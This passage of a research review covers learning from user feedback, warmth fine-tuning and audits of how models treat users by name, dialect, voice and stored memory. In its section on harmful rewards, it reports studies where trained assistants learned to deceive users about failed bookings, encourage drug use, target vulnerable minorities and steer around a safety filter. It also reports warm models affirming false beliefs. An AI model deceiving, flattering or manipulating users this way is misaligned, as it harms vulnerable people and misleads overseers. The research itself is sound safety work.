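| Rewrites without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without the persona | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards using the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting replies from scratch, without any feedback, raised the win rate by 14 points, and using the complaint added another 6. On AlpacaEval, complaints and personas made almost no difference, which is unsurprising if they mainly teach a model what particular people want. In a study, ten participants preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of comparisons. The participants didn't compare the trained models with the controls, so their choices don't show how much the feedback contributed.

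Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the training conversations with Llama's, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so a user's complaint might not fit the Llama reply it was used to correct. Their improvement on reasoning tests, from an average of 26.5% to 31.8%, came from simulated users who pointed out faulty steps in mathematical solutions that human annotators had already located. It is therefore not evidence about real users either.

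The method depends heavily on selecting good feedback. Training improved the score on the user-based test by 23.4 points when a reward model filtered the rewrites, but by only 2.5 points without the filter. Some users made complaints that contradicted their earlier requests, and others pushed for harmful output.

### Is the feedback too noisy?

Liu and colleagues got more mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini write better replies to requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new replies. With WildChat data, Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, rose from 5.8 to 6.3 when GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 52 to 32. Vicuna's scores moved in the same directions.

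Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes may make a model follow explicit instructions less closely. An example from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) shows how this could happen. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. If a developer fine-tunes a model to give the corrected recipe in response to the original request, the model learns to offer vegan pasta to people who never asked for it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it classified only 48% as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Jin and colleagues' personas reduce this problem because the model can learn to give the vegan recipe only to users with a matching history.

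Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that the usual tests underestimate the value of feedback. They took replies by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts and had Gemini 3 Flash add errors to them. One altered reply contained a database command that deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to improve the faulty replies, with and without a simulated complaint. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

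| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash, introduced errors | 86% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B, introduced errors | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% |

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions without seeing the complaints. For the introduced errors, it preferred Gemini 3 Flash's uninformed revision in 38% of cases and the informed one in 27%, and called the rest ties. Even when only the informed revision had fixed the error, it chose that revision 55% of the time, so an LLM judge can evidently miss an error that the user noticed.

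The figures for real complaints are less reliable, because the automatic check on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human annotators. The experiment also tested revisions without training a model on them. Liu and colleagues' results can't be fully explained by the judge not seeing the complaint. When they showed the complaint to a reward model in one comparison, it still preferred the reply written with the complaint only 48% of the time.

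If reward models overlook the same errors, Jin and colleagues' filter may remove corrections that only the user could have supplied, because it discards any rewrite that scores lower than the original. It probably also removes a good deal of bad feedback, since training achieved little without it.

### When users reward harmful replies

Praise is also an unreliable guide. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations in which people mostly try out and compare models, Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic and less well written than random ones. Many came from people attempting jailbreaks, who praised harmful replies to encourage more of them.

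In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on this kind of approval. They started with Llama 3 8B and four types of conversation. In each round, language models playing users rated the assistant's replies, and the researchers used KTO to train the assistant on the replies with especially high or low ratings. The updated assistant then produced the conversations for the next round.

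| The user's situation | What earns approval | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| Wants to book a ticket, but a hidden error prevents it | Not mentioning the error | To claim success or discourage the booking |
| Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
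| Asks a politically slanted question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original assistant had behaved well in nearly all of these situations, apart from some of the requests for advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar changes.

Many real users would be grateful for honest advice about drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first scenario with a population in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The assistant learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the prompts described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

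Training can teach an assistant to treat vulnerable users differently even when they are a small minority. As a simplified example, suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement earns 1 point from them but loses 1 point with anyone else. If the assistant can't tell who is vulnerable, encouragement loses 0.96 points on average, so training suppresses it. If the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, the assistant earns the most reward by encouraging those users and giving everyone else sound advice. The same policy earns the most reward with an even smaller minority, though it may take longer to learn. This is implicit personalisation, and in this case it harms vulnerable users.

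Standard evaluations mostly did not detect the change. Even when every user rewarded harmful replies, training often made no difference to scores on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests or on a test of toxic language. When only 2% of users did, the scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. General test questions don't include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so to detect it a developer would have to examine replies to prompts like those used in training.

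Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety data into each training round, but this did little to reduce the harm in the drug-use scenario and similar conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The added data improved benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful replies before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The assistant might ask, for example, whether the user really wants to visit New York in such bad weather.

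Instructions made some of the simulators reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. Williams and colleagues call the setup for the undecided users unrealistic. Suh and colleagues later found that people liked an assistant no better when it was trained with a role-playing simulator, which is another reason not to treat the rates of harm as predictions. Some real users do reward harmful output, as the praise for jailbroken replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M shows. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides related evidence from real evaluators, although they approved work that looked correct, and none of them was in a vulnerable state.

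### Training for warmth

A developer can also train an assistant to have a manner people enjoy, without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of friendliness and trustworthiness. They count a reply as sycophantic if it affirms a belief the user has stated, whether or not the belief is correct. Warmth and sycophancy can occur separately. A doctor can kindly explain that antibiotics won't cure flu, and a curt "Correct" to a false claim is sycophantic without being warm.

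Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or accuracy. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two versions of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They then asked the models about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models rejected it, but a warm model might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

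The original models answered 4% to 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the test. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rates were.

| Added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

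The increases of 10 to 30 points reported in the abstract are higher than the average for ordinary questions. The warm models' error rate was also about 7 points higher even when the user had expressed no opinion, so sycophancy toward the user's false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points in that row.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter on average, but adjusting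 for length only reduced the main effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

### Is warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this experiment lacked the most important control, a model trained on the original replies. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each. Each table cell gives accuracy before training, after training on the original replies, and after training on warm rewrites.

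| | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 | 74 / 65 / 65% | 66 / 64 / 60% | 59 / 57 / 56% |
| Qwen3 | 82 / 73 / 76% | 54 / 49 / 45% | 66 / 63 / 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 / 70 / 71% | 49 / 35 / 44% | 68 / 58 / 59% |

Training on the original replies usually lowered test scores about as much as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests' short factual questions. Warmth may still have had some effect, since the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points lower on TriviaQA than the versions trained on the original replies.

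The result casts doubt on how much of the decline in small models comes from warmth, but it doesn't settle the question for the larger models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. The cold control in Ibrahim and colleagues' study also shows that fine-tuning on these conversations need not reduce a larger model's accuracy. However, the cold rewrites may have removed errors or padding from the original replies, so this control isn't neutral. Comparing the larger models after training on the original, warm or cold replies to the same 1,617 conversations could resolve this.

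Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test is less informative because the scores were too close to zero to show much of an increase in sycophancy. Llama chose the non-sycophantic answer only 3.7% of the time before training, 4.2% after training on the original replies and 3.6% after training on the warm ones. These results are therefore weak evidence for or against Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models defer more to false beliefs.

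Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, also increased errors, though by less and not as consistently as fine-tuning did. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Fine-tuning data can't explain that fall, but chattier phrasing may explain some of it, because the test required answers to match the reference wording. The same instruction raised Llama's score on a mathematics test from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to write out its reasoning.

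### Can a model be warm and accurate?

Shi and colleagues also trained the three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. One version used warm replies throughout. An adaptive version used a direct tone for mathematics and logic, a firm one for users' mistaken opinions, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. Under this training, even the uniformly warm version of Llama kept its original scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, so warmth doesn't always reduce factual accuracy.

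The uniformly warm versions, however, scored lower than the original models in all three cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. It checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pushes it to. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth, while its adaptive version scored 42%. Qwen3's fell from 31% to 22%, but its adaptive version scored 51%. These results are evidence against the paper's claim that warmth is not the root cause, at least for this kind of honesty. But the firm replies may also have taught the adaptive models when to disagree, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

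The adaptive models also showed less empathy than the uniformly warm ones, which automatic raters scored above both the adaptive and original versions in 17 of 18 comparisons. Adaptive training raised Llama's rate of non-sycophantic answers to only 9.6%. In a single preliminary run that used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly in another model, empathy increased but factual recall and honesty declined.

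*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests adding a persona with low agreeableness during fine-tuning. The resulting models were safer than ones trained for warmth in the usual way, and their replies were still warmer than the original models'. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. This suggests that developers can make a model friendly without making it more likely to comply with unsafe requests, though such compliance is different from endorsing a false belief.

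A sad user with a mistaken belief needs warmth and disagreement in the same reply. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree warmly, such as skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues' adaptive data mostly kept warmth and disagreement apart, because they chose one tone for each source of examples.

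## Audits: how answers change with who seems to be asking

### How an audit works

Researchers audit a model for differences in how it treats users by repeating a request and changing only a sign of who is asking, such as a first name, a dialect, a voice or a statement like "I am a senior citizen". Social scientists have long tested employers in this way. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg had a 50% higher callback rate than those with distinctly Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

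Chatbots complicate the design because they can answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a model suggests teaching in half of its replies and engineering in the other half, whatever the user's name. If Emily and Michael each get one reply, there is a 25% chance that she gets teaching and he gets engineering, which looks like a stereotype. There is also a 25% chance of the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped ones, which gives zero here. If the model suggested teaching to Emily 60% of the time and to Michael 40% of the time, 36% of pairs would fit the stereotype and 16% would reverse it, a net rate of 20%.

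A real difference in answers can have three sources. The model may have learned in pretraining to associate a name or dialect with certain jobs or traits. Reward training may have taught it to treat people differently, for example because raters disliked a dialect. The model may also infer something about the user during the conversation and adjust its answer. These sources can combine, since a model needs a learned association to infer anything from a name. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to compare a model before and after reward training, or test reward models directly.

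### Dialect, human feedback and reward models

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models responded to tweets in African American English and in standard American English. Many of the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up" and its translation, which begins "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability that a model gave to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They called the associations these prompts revealed covert, because the prompts never mentioned race, and measured overt associations with prompts that named African Americans.

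The overt and covert associations often conflicted. GPT-4's five strongest overt associations were all positive (passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant), while its five strongest covert ones were all negative (suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant). Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against dialects or unusual spelling could not explain the result.

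To see what human feedback had changed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the strongest overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The covert ones barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03. (The journal's text gives the first figure without a minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), includes the sign, which fits the reported test statistic better.)

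Feedback training therefore seems to have improved GPT-3.5's associations with African Americans as a named group, but not changed its associations with their dialect much. Hofmann and colleagues also write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but they found no significant increase when they compared the two models directly. That comparison used only nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. The two models also differ in ways other than human feedback.

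The associations affected hypothetical decisions. When a defendant's text was the only evidence in a trial, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and in 62.1% if it was in standard English. Because these judgements are about a third person, they don't show how a model replies to a user who writes in the dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested reward models on RewardBench, a standard test in which a model has to give the better of two replies the higher score. They used published grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 prompts and their replies into African American English (which they call African American Language). All 17 reward models chose the better reply less often after translation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models.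 One reward model scored a refusal higher when the user asked "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored a reply that supplied a PIN higher when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The researchers also checked whether reward models score a reply lower just because it is in the dialect. With the rule-based translations, all 17 models gave the mainstream version a higher average score. With 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English and two showed no significant preference. Awkward translation may explain part of the difference, since speakers of the dialect had rated text from one of the two translation tools only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike the replies that reward models usually score, so the results from them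 are inconclusive too.

Even when the prompt was in African American English, every reward model scored replies in mainstream English above replies in that dialect. Training on such a reward would push an assistant towards mainstream English. However, this test relied on the same rule-based translations, so the fall in accuracy is better evidence of a fault, because both replies in each of those pairs had gone through the same translation. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference data contain too little African American English for reward models to learn from. They did not train assistants with these reward models, so the effect on users is unknown.

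Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI found a more favourable effect of reward training. They compared several OpenAI models, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, before and after reinforcement learning. Stereotyped differences linked to the user's name were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards.

This reduction is a little surprising, because raters don't compare Emily's reply with Michael's. One example suggests how it could happen. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for Melissa and a passage about chromosomes for Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. If reward training makes a model settle on the right answer, a name would influence the reply less. This would help less with open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, and not at all when the reward model misreads a dialect.

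### Names in ordinary requests

OpenAI's study also measured how the answers of six finished models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, changed with the user's name. The researchers took prompts from 1.1 million real ChatGPT conversations, mostly from 2023, and varied the name that the model had stored for the user. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies with the names hidden. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype and, if so, which reply would go to whom.

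The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. In a random sample of conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Requests for stories produced the most. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate for these was above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. (Rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT's memory supplied the name as when the user's custom instructions did.)

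GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users, so the low rates for race are less certain. An average over all conversations can also hide large differences on particular questions. When a prompt asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the user's name affected which meaning ChatGPT chose. Replacing "5" with "some" removed the difference. The models are now at least two years old, and outsiders can't rerun the study on the same private conversations.

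Recommendations leave a model more freedom than factual questions do. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kantharuban and colleagues that stating or implying a user's race led models to make stereotyped recommendations, even when nobody had asked for personalised ones. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) that soft hints about a user were enough to make models personalise implicitly, based on stereotypes.

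### Different cues, different conclusions

Most audits use one kind of cue to represent a whole group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of cue matters. It used requests for medical, salary and legal advice where the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss.

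The prompts signalled that the user was Black or white, and male or female, in several ways. Some included a first name as if from the assistant's memory, and others stated the user's race and gender outright. A third set began with an earlier conversation between a chatbot and someone of that race or gender. For race, some prompts also used questions translated into African American English. There were 14.8 million prompts in total. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to answer with "yes", "no" or a number.

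The researchers first measured how much each cue changed a model's answers compared with its answers without any cue. Three lists of names, with little overlap between them, had nearly identical effects (a correlation of about 0.99). The effects of names and stated identity correlated at about 0.84. The effects of earlier conversations correlated with those of other cues at about 0.7, while the effects of dialect did so at only 0.49.

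When the type of cue stayed the same, the shifts in answers for Black and white users correlated at 0.98. The form of the cue therefore affected the answers more than the group it signalled. Much of the shift may come from adding any name or earlier conversation to the prompt, whichever group it signals.

Tonneau and colleagues then checked which group received more favourable answers in each of the nine combinations of model and task. For race and for gender, at least two cues gave opposite results, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, in eight of the nine combinations. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to get more positive replies with some cues and fewer with others. The result from a single cue differed from the majority result 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine combinations, while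 names rarely did.

These counts don't measure the size of the differences. Names and earlier conversations usually produced almost equal outcomes for Black and white users, so a reversal can involve a very small gap. The majority direction may also be wrong. But the result shows that an auditor who finds that names make no difference can't conclude that a model treats Black and white users alike, because their ways of writing may still affect its answers. OpenAI's finding of small name effects and Hofmann and colleagues' finding of large dialect effects can therefore both be correct.

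One reason for the disagreement is that models recognise some cues much more often than others. Tonneau and colleagues asked each model to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model identified users with a Black-associated cue as Black.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated race | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
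| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Cues meant to signal race also change a question's reading level. Translating the question into African American English lowers its score on a standard measure of reading level, while adding an earlier conversation raises it. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations, and the model's prediction of race did so in seven. Once both were accounted for, the race that the researchers meant to signal added little predictive power.

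When asked directly, OLMo 2 never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. A model may therefore treat speakers of a dialect differently without first inferring their race, although Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a direct question may not reveal everything the model represents. Worse advice is just as bad for the user if grammar caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding users' names, for example, would not stop a model from responding to dialect.

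Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people really use, reporting the result for each one and checking what else each cue changes. Their experiment covered only two racial groups in the United States and very short answers. They also had no "white dialect" to compare with African American English, so they used standard English. Other studies from 2026 that allowed free-form replies also found that results depend on the cue.

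### Stated identity and the quality of answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, studied how statements such as "I am a teenager" in a prompt affect the quality of answers. They tested 18 identities based on education, religion, race, work, age and gender. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, varied by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. A probe of the model's internal activity could tell true from false answers about equally well for all 18. The model apparently still had the relevant knowledge, but the stated identity affected which answer it gave.

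One method reduces this variation by removing explicit but irrelevant statements of identity before the model answers. A program finds the identity statements in a request, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information the user needs. The age should stay in "As a senior citizen, which vaccines should I have?" but can go in "As a senior citizen, what is the capital of Peru?" The system answers the edited request. It can then adjust the answer's tone to suit the user, as long as a further check finds no change in meaning.

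Zhang and colleagues tested three models on factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and refusal of harmful requests. For each identity, they measured how far a model's score was from its average across all 18 identities. The typical distance was below 1 point in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, but it reached 4.5 points for gpt-oss-20B on general knowledge.

The paper reports that removing irrelevant identities cut this variation by 77% on average. The large gpt-oss result strongly affects that figure, and a simple average of the twelve reductions is about 69%. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity was less reliable, and it increased the variation on the refusal test by 32%.

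Some reduction was almost inevitable, because removing the identities turns 18 versions of a question into one. Deciding which identities matter is harder, and a mistake could remove something the user needed the model to know. The method also detects only explicit statements. It would leave a dialect or a revealing choice of topic in place, so it can't correct most of the differences Tonneau and colleagues found with those cues. Translating every request into mainstream English might remove some of those differences, but it could distort what the user meant.

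### Profiles that make people look alike

Some systems give the model a profile of the user on purpose. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this helps a model predict an individual's values. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and politics. The models then tried to answer 55 of the survey's questions as each respondent would.

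Profiles raised the average correlation between predicted and real answers in five of the seven models, but also tended to pull the predictions towards the middle of the person's demographic group. Zhong and colleagues counted how often a model's answers were closer to that middle than the person's own answers were. When they compared people with other members of their group instead, the other member's answers were closer about 50% of the time.

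| | Correlation without profile | Correlation with profile | Closer to the group's middle, with profile | Closer to the group's middle, with conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 55% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 69% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 83% | 72% |

Zhong and colleagues call this pattern "alignment by stereotyping", but any good predictor with so little information would produce some of it. Suppose three people with identical profiles would answer a question with 2, 5 and 8. A model that has only their profile minimises its average error by predicting 5 for all of them, although it is wrong about two. Its predictions are more alike than the people's answers, without reflecting any prejudice about the group. The harm comes if an assistant treats the prediction as the person's own opinion, for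 example by leaving out options it predicts the person would dislike. This explanation fits Qwen2.5 7B less well, because adding profiles made its answers both more alike and less accurate.

In the last column, the models received a conversation about careers or investments instead of a profile. Their answers were usually further from the group's middle, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a partial recovery of individuality. But GPT-5.1's correlation with people's real answers fell from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, so its predictions may have moved away from the group without moving closer to the individual. A language model played the user in these conversations, although in a check on 80 real conversations, three of four models were also pulled less towards the group.

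### Voices

A voice can reveal a speaker's age or gender even when the words do not. Ambilduke and colleagues tested eight models that accept speech. They measured stereotyping by playing a model someone's speech and having it choose between a continuation that fit a stereotype and one that contradicted it. A balanced model would choose each half the time. They measured personalisation by asking for a reply suited to the speaker, such as the one product marked for men or for women in an otherwise identical list.

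The table shows results for elderly speakers. The last column adds a written statement of the speaker's age.

| | Recognises an elderly voice | Stereotyped choices, voice alone | Stereotyped choices, age stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MOSS-Audio | 96% | 60% | 79% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88% | 53% | 85% |
| Voxtral | 13% | 49% | 76% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44% | 54% |

Voxtral's answers seemed balanced when it had only the voice, but it seldom recognised elderly speakers. Once the researchers stated the speaker's age, it chose the stereotype about three-quarters of the time. A model can therefore pass an audit because it misses a cue such as age, and a later version that detects the cue could fail. Qwen3-Omni usually recognised elderly voices, but the speaker's age had little effect on its answers until it was given in writing. Replacing the speech with text produced similar patterns, which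 suggests that most of the stereotyping came from the underlying language model.

Models that were better at picking the product or advice suited to the speaker's gender also tended to make more stereotyped choices when gender was irrelevant. Stating the speaker's gender improved personalisation but also increased stereotyping. With only eight models, the relationship across models is suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the models that personalise better respond more strongly to gender whether or not it is relevant.

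The trade-off was weaker for age. When asked to match the speaker's style, the models shifted towards childlike answers even when the speaker was an adult. Ambilduke and colleagues suspect that training on speech gave the models a conversational manner similar to how people talk to children. These tests used synthetic voices, so results with real speakers might differ somewhat.

### When should a model adapt?

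Ambilduke and colleagues count adaptation to age or gender as desirable only when the user asks for it. They point out that some other tests of speech models give higher scores to replies tailored to the speaker's gender without any request, so the same reply can count as good personalisation in one test and stereotyping in another. This rule leaves the decision with the user and prevents most unwanted guesses, but it also rules out some useful help, since a child who asks how volcanoes work is unlikely to add that she wants an explanation for a seven-year-old.

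Zhang and colleagues' rule is more permissive, since it keeps any stated trait that changes the information a user needs. It works well for medical questions that depend on age or sex, but how well it suits matters of taste is less clear. OpenAI's study found that ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, and some of those users may have been pleased. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that using such cues could increase the expected benefit to users, but note that a name doesn't reliably reveal a person's background. As the earlier arithmetic showed, sorting people by a cue can raise average satisfaction while giving worse answers to those who differ from their group.

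The case for acting on a guess about the user is strongest when the guessed trait clearly bears on the answer and the user can easily notice and correct a mistake. If an explanation is slightly too simple, the user can ask for more detail. Mistakes in career advice are often harder to notice, because someone who never hears about engineering may not know that the model left it out. The model can instead ask about the person's interests or offer a range of options, neither of which requires guessing their gender.

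Mire and colleagues argue that speakers of African American English should have a say in how models handle their dialect. Some speakers already switch to mainstream English to get better results from language technology, and find the extra work frustrating. However, better recognition of the dialect could make surveillance of its speakers easier. Speakers also may not want a chatbot to imitate them. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025) in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

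Understanding a dialect and replying in it are separate abilities that call for different decisions. A developer doesn't need to survey users' preferences to justify making a model as accurate for speakers of African American English as for everyone else. Whether the model should reply in the dialect is a matter of taste, and speakers disagree about it. Consulting them can help the developer set a sensible default, but each user should be able to change it.

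## Audits: how stored memories and profiles change answers

An assistant that stores information about its users needs to guess less about them from their names or dialects. This information can make replies more useful, but a model can also misuse it.

### How developers fit an assistant to one person

The simplest method is a profile, which is text placed in the prompt before the user's message. ChatGPT users can write one themselves as "custom instructions". A language model can also build one by extracting short statements, such as "is vegetarian", from past conversations. Commercial assistants usually seem to insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, judging by prompts extracted from them and cited in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Other systems use retrieval, in which a search program picks the stored statements closest in meaning to the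 current request.

Users can't easily predict what a system will store. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to get ChatGPT to store political views in new accounts by repeating statements up to ten times, but it saved nothing. When they discussed their reasons instead, it saved a view on abortion after eight messages. It then saved "I support DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion) immediately.

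Developers can also use a person's choices between replies to personalise the reward. In variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, the reward $r(x,y,z)$ depends on the prompt, the reply and $z$, a short list of numbers that represents one person's tastes. A network called an encoder reads some of the person's past comparisons, $D_u$, and outputs a probability distribution over $z$. Training maximises

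$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\left[\log P(\text{the person's choices}\mid z)\right]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

The first term favours values of $z$ that predict the choices well under the Bradley-Terry formula. The second keeps the distribution close to a general starting distribution, $p(z)$, so that a few comparisons don't make the model overconfident. The constant $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

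Suppose half of all users like brief replies, half like detailed ones, and everyone picks their preferred kind 80% of the time. A standard reward model scores the two kinds equally. The probability that a particular user likes brief replies is 50% before she has picked any, 80% after she picks a brief reply once, and 98% after she does so three times in a row.

A personal reward also removes the moderating influence of other raters. Suppose raters in general prefer agreement in 62% of comparisons, but one user prefers it in 90%. If the model agreed half the time before training, then at an optimisation pressure of 1, training on the shared reward raises that rate to 62%, and training on the user's personal reward raises it to 90%.

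| Method | What the system stores | Do one user's data change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions or profile | Text for the prompt | No |
| Extracted memories, with or without retrieval | Statements from past conversations | No |
| Variational preference learning | Past choices, summarised as $z$ | Only if they are part of the shared training data |
| Fine-tuning for one person | A personal set of weights | Yes |

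Most of the audits below change only the text in the prompt. A difference in the replies may come from the model, the program that extracted the memories, or the instruction to use them, so it doesn't by itself show that preference training caused it.

### One request and three failures

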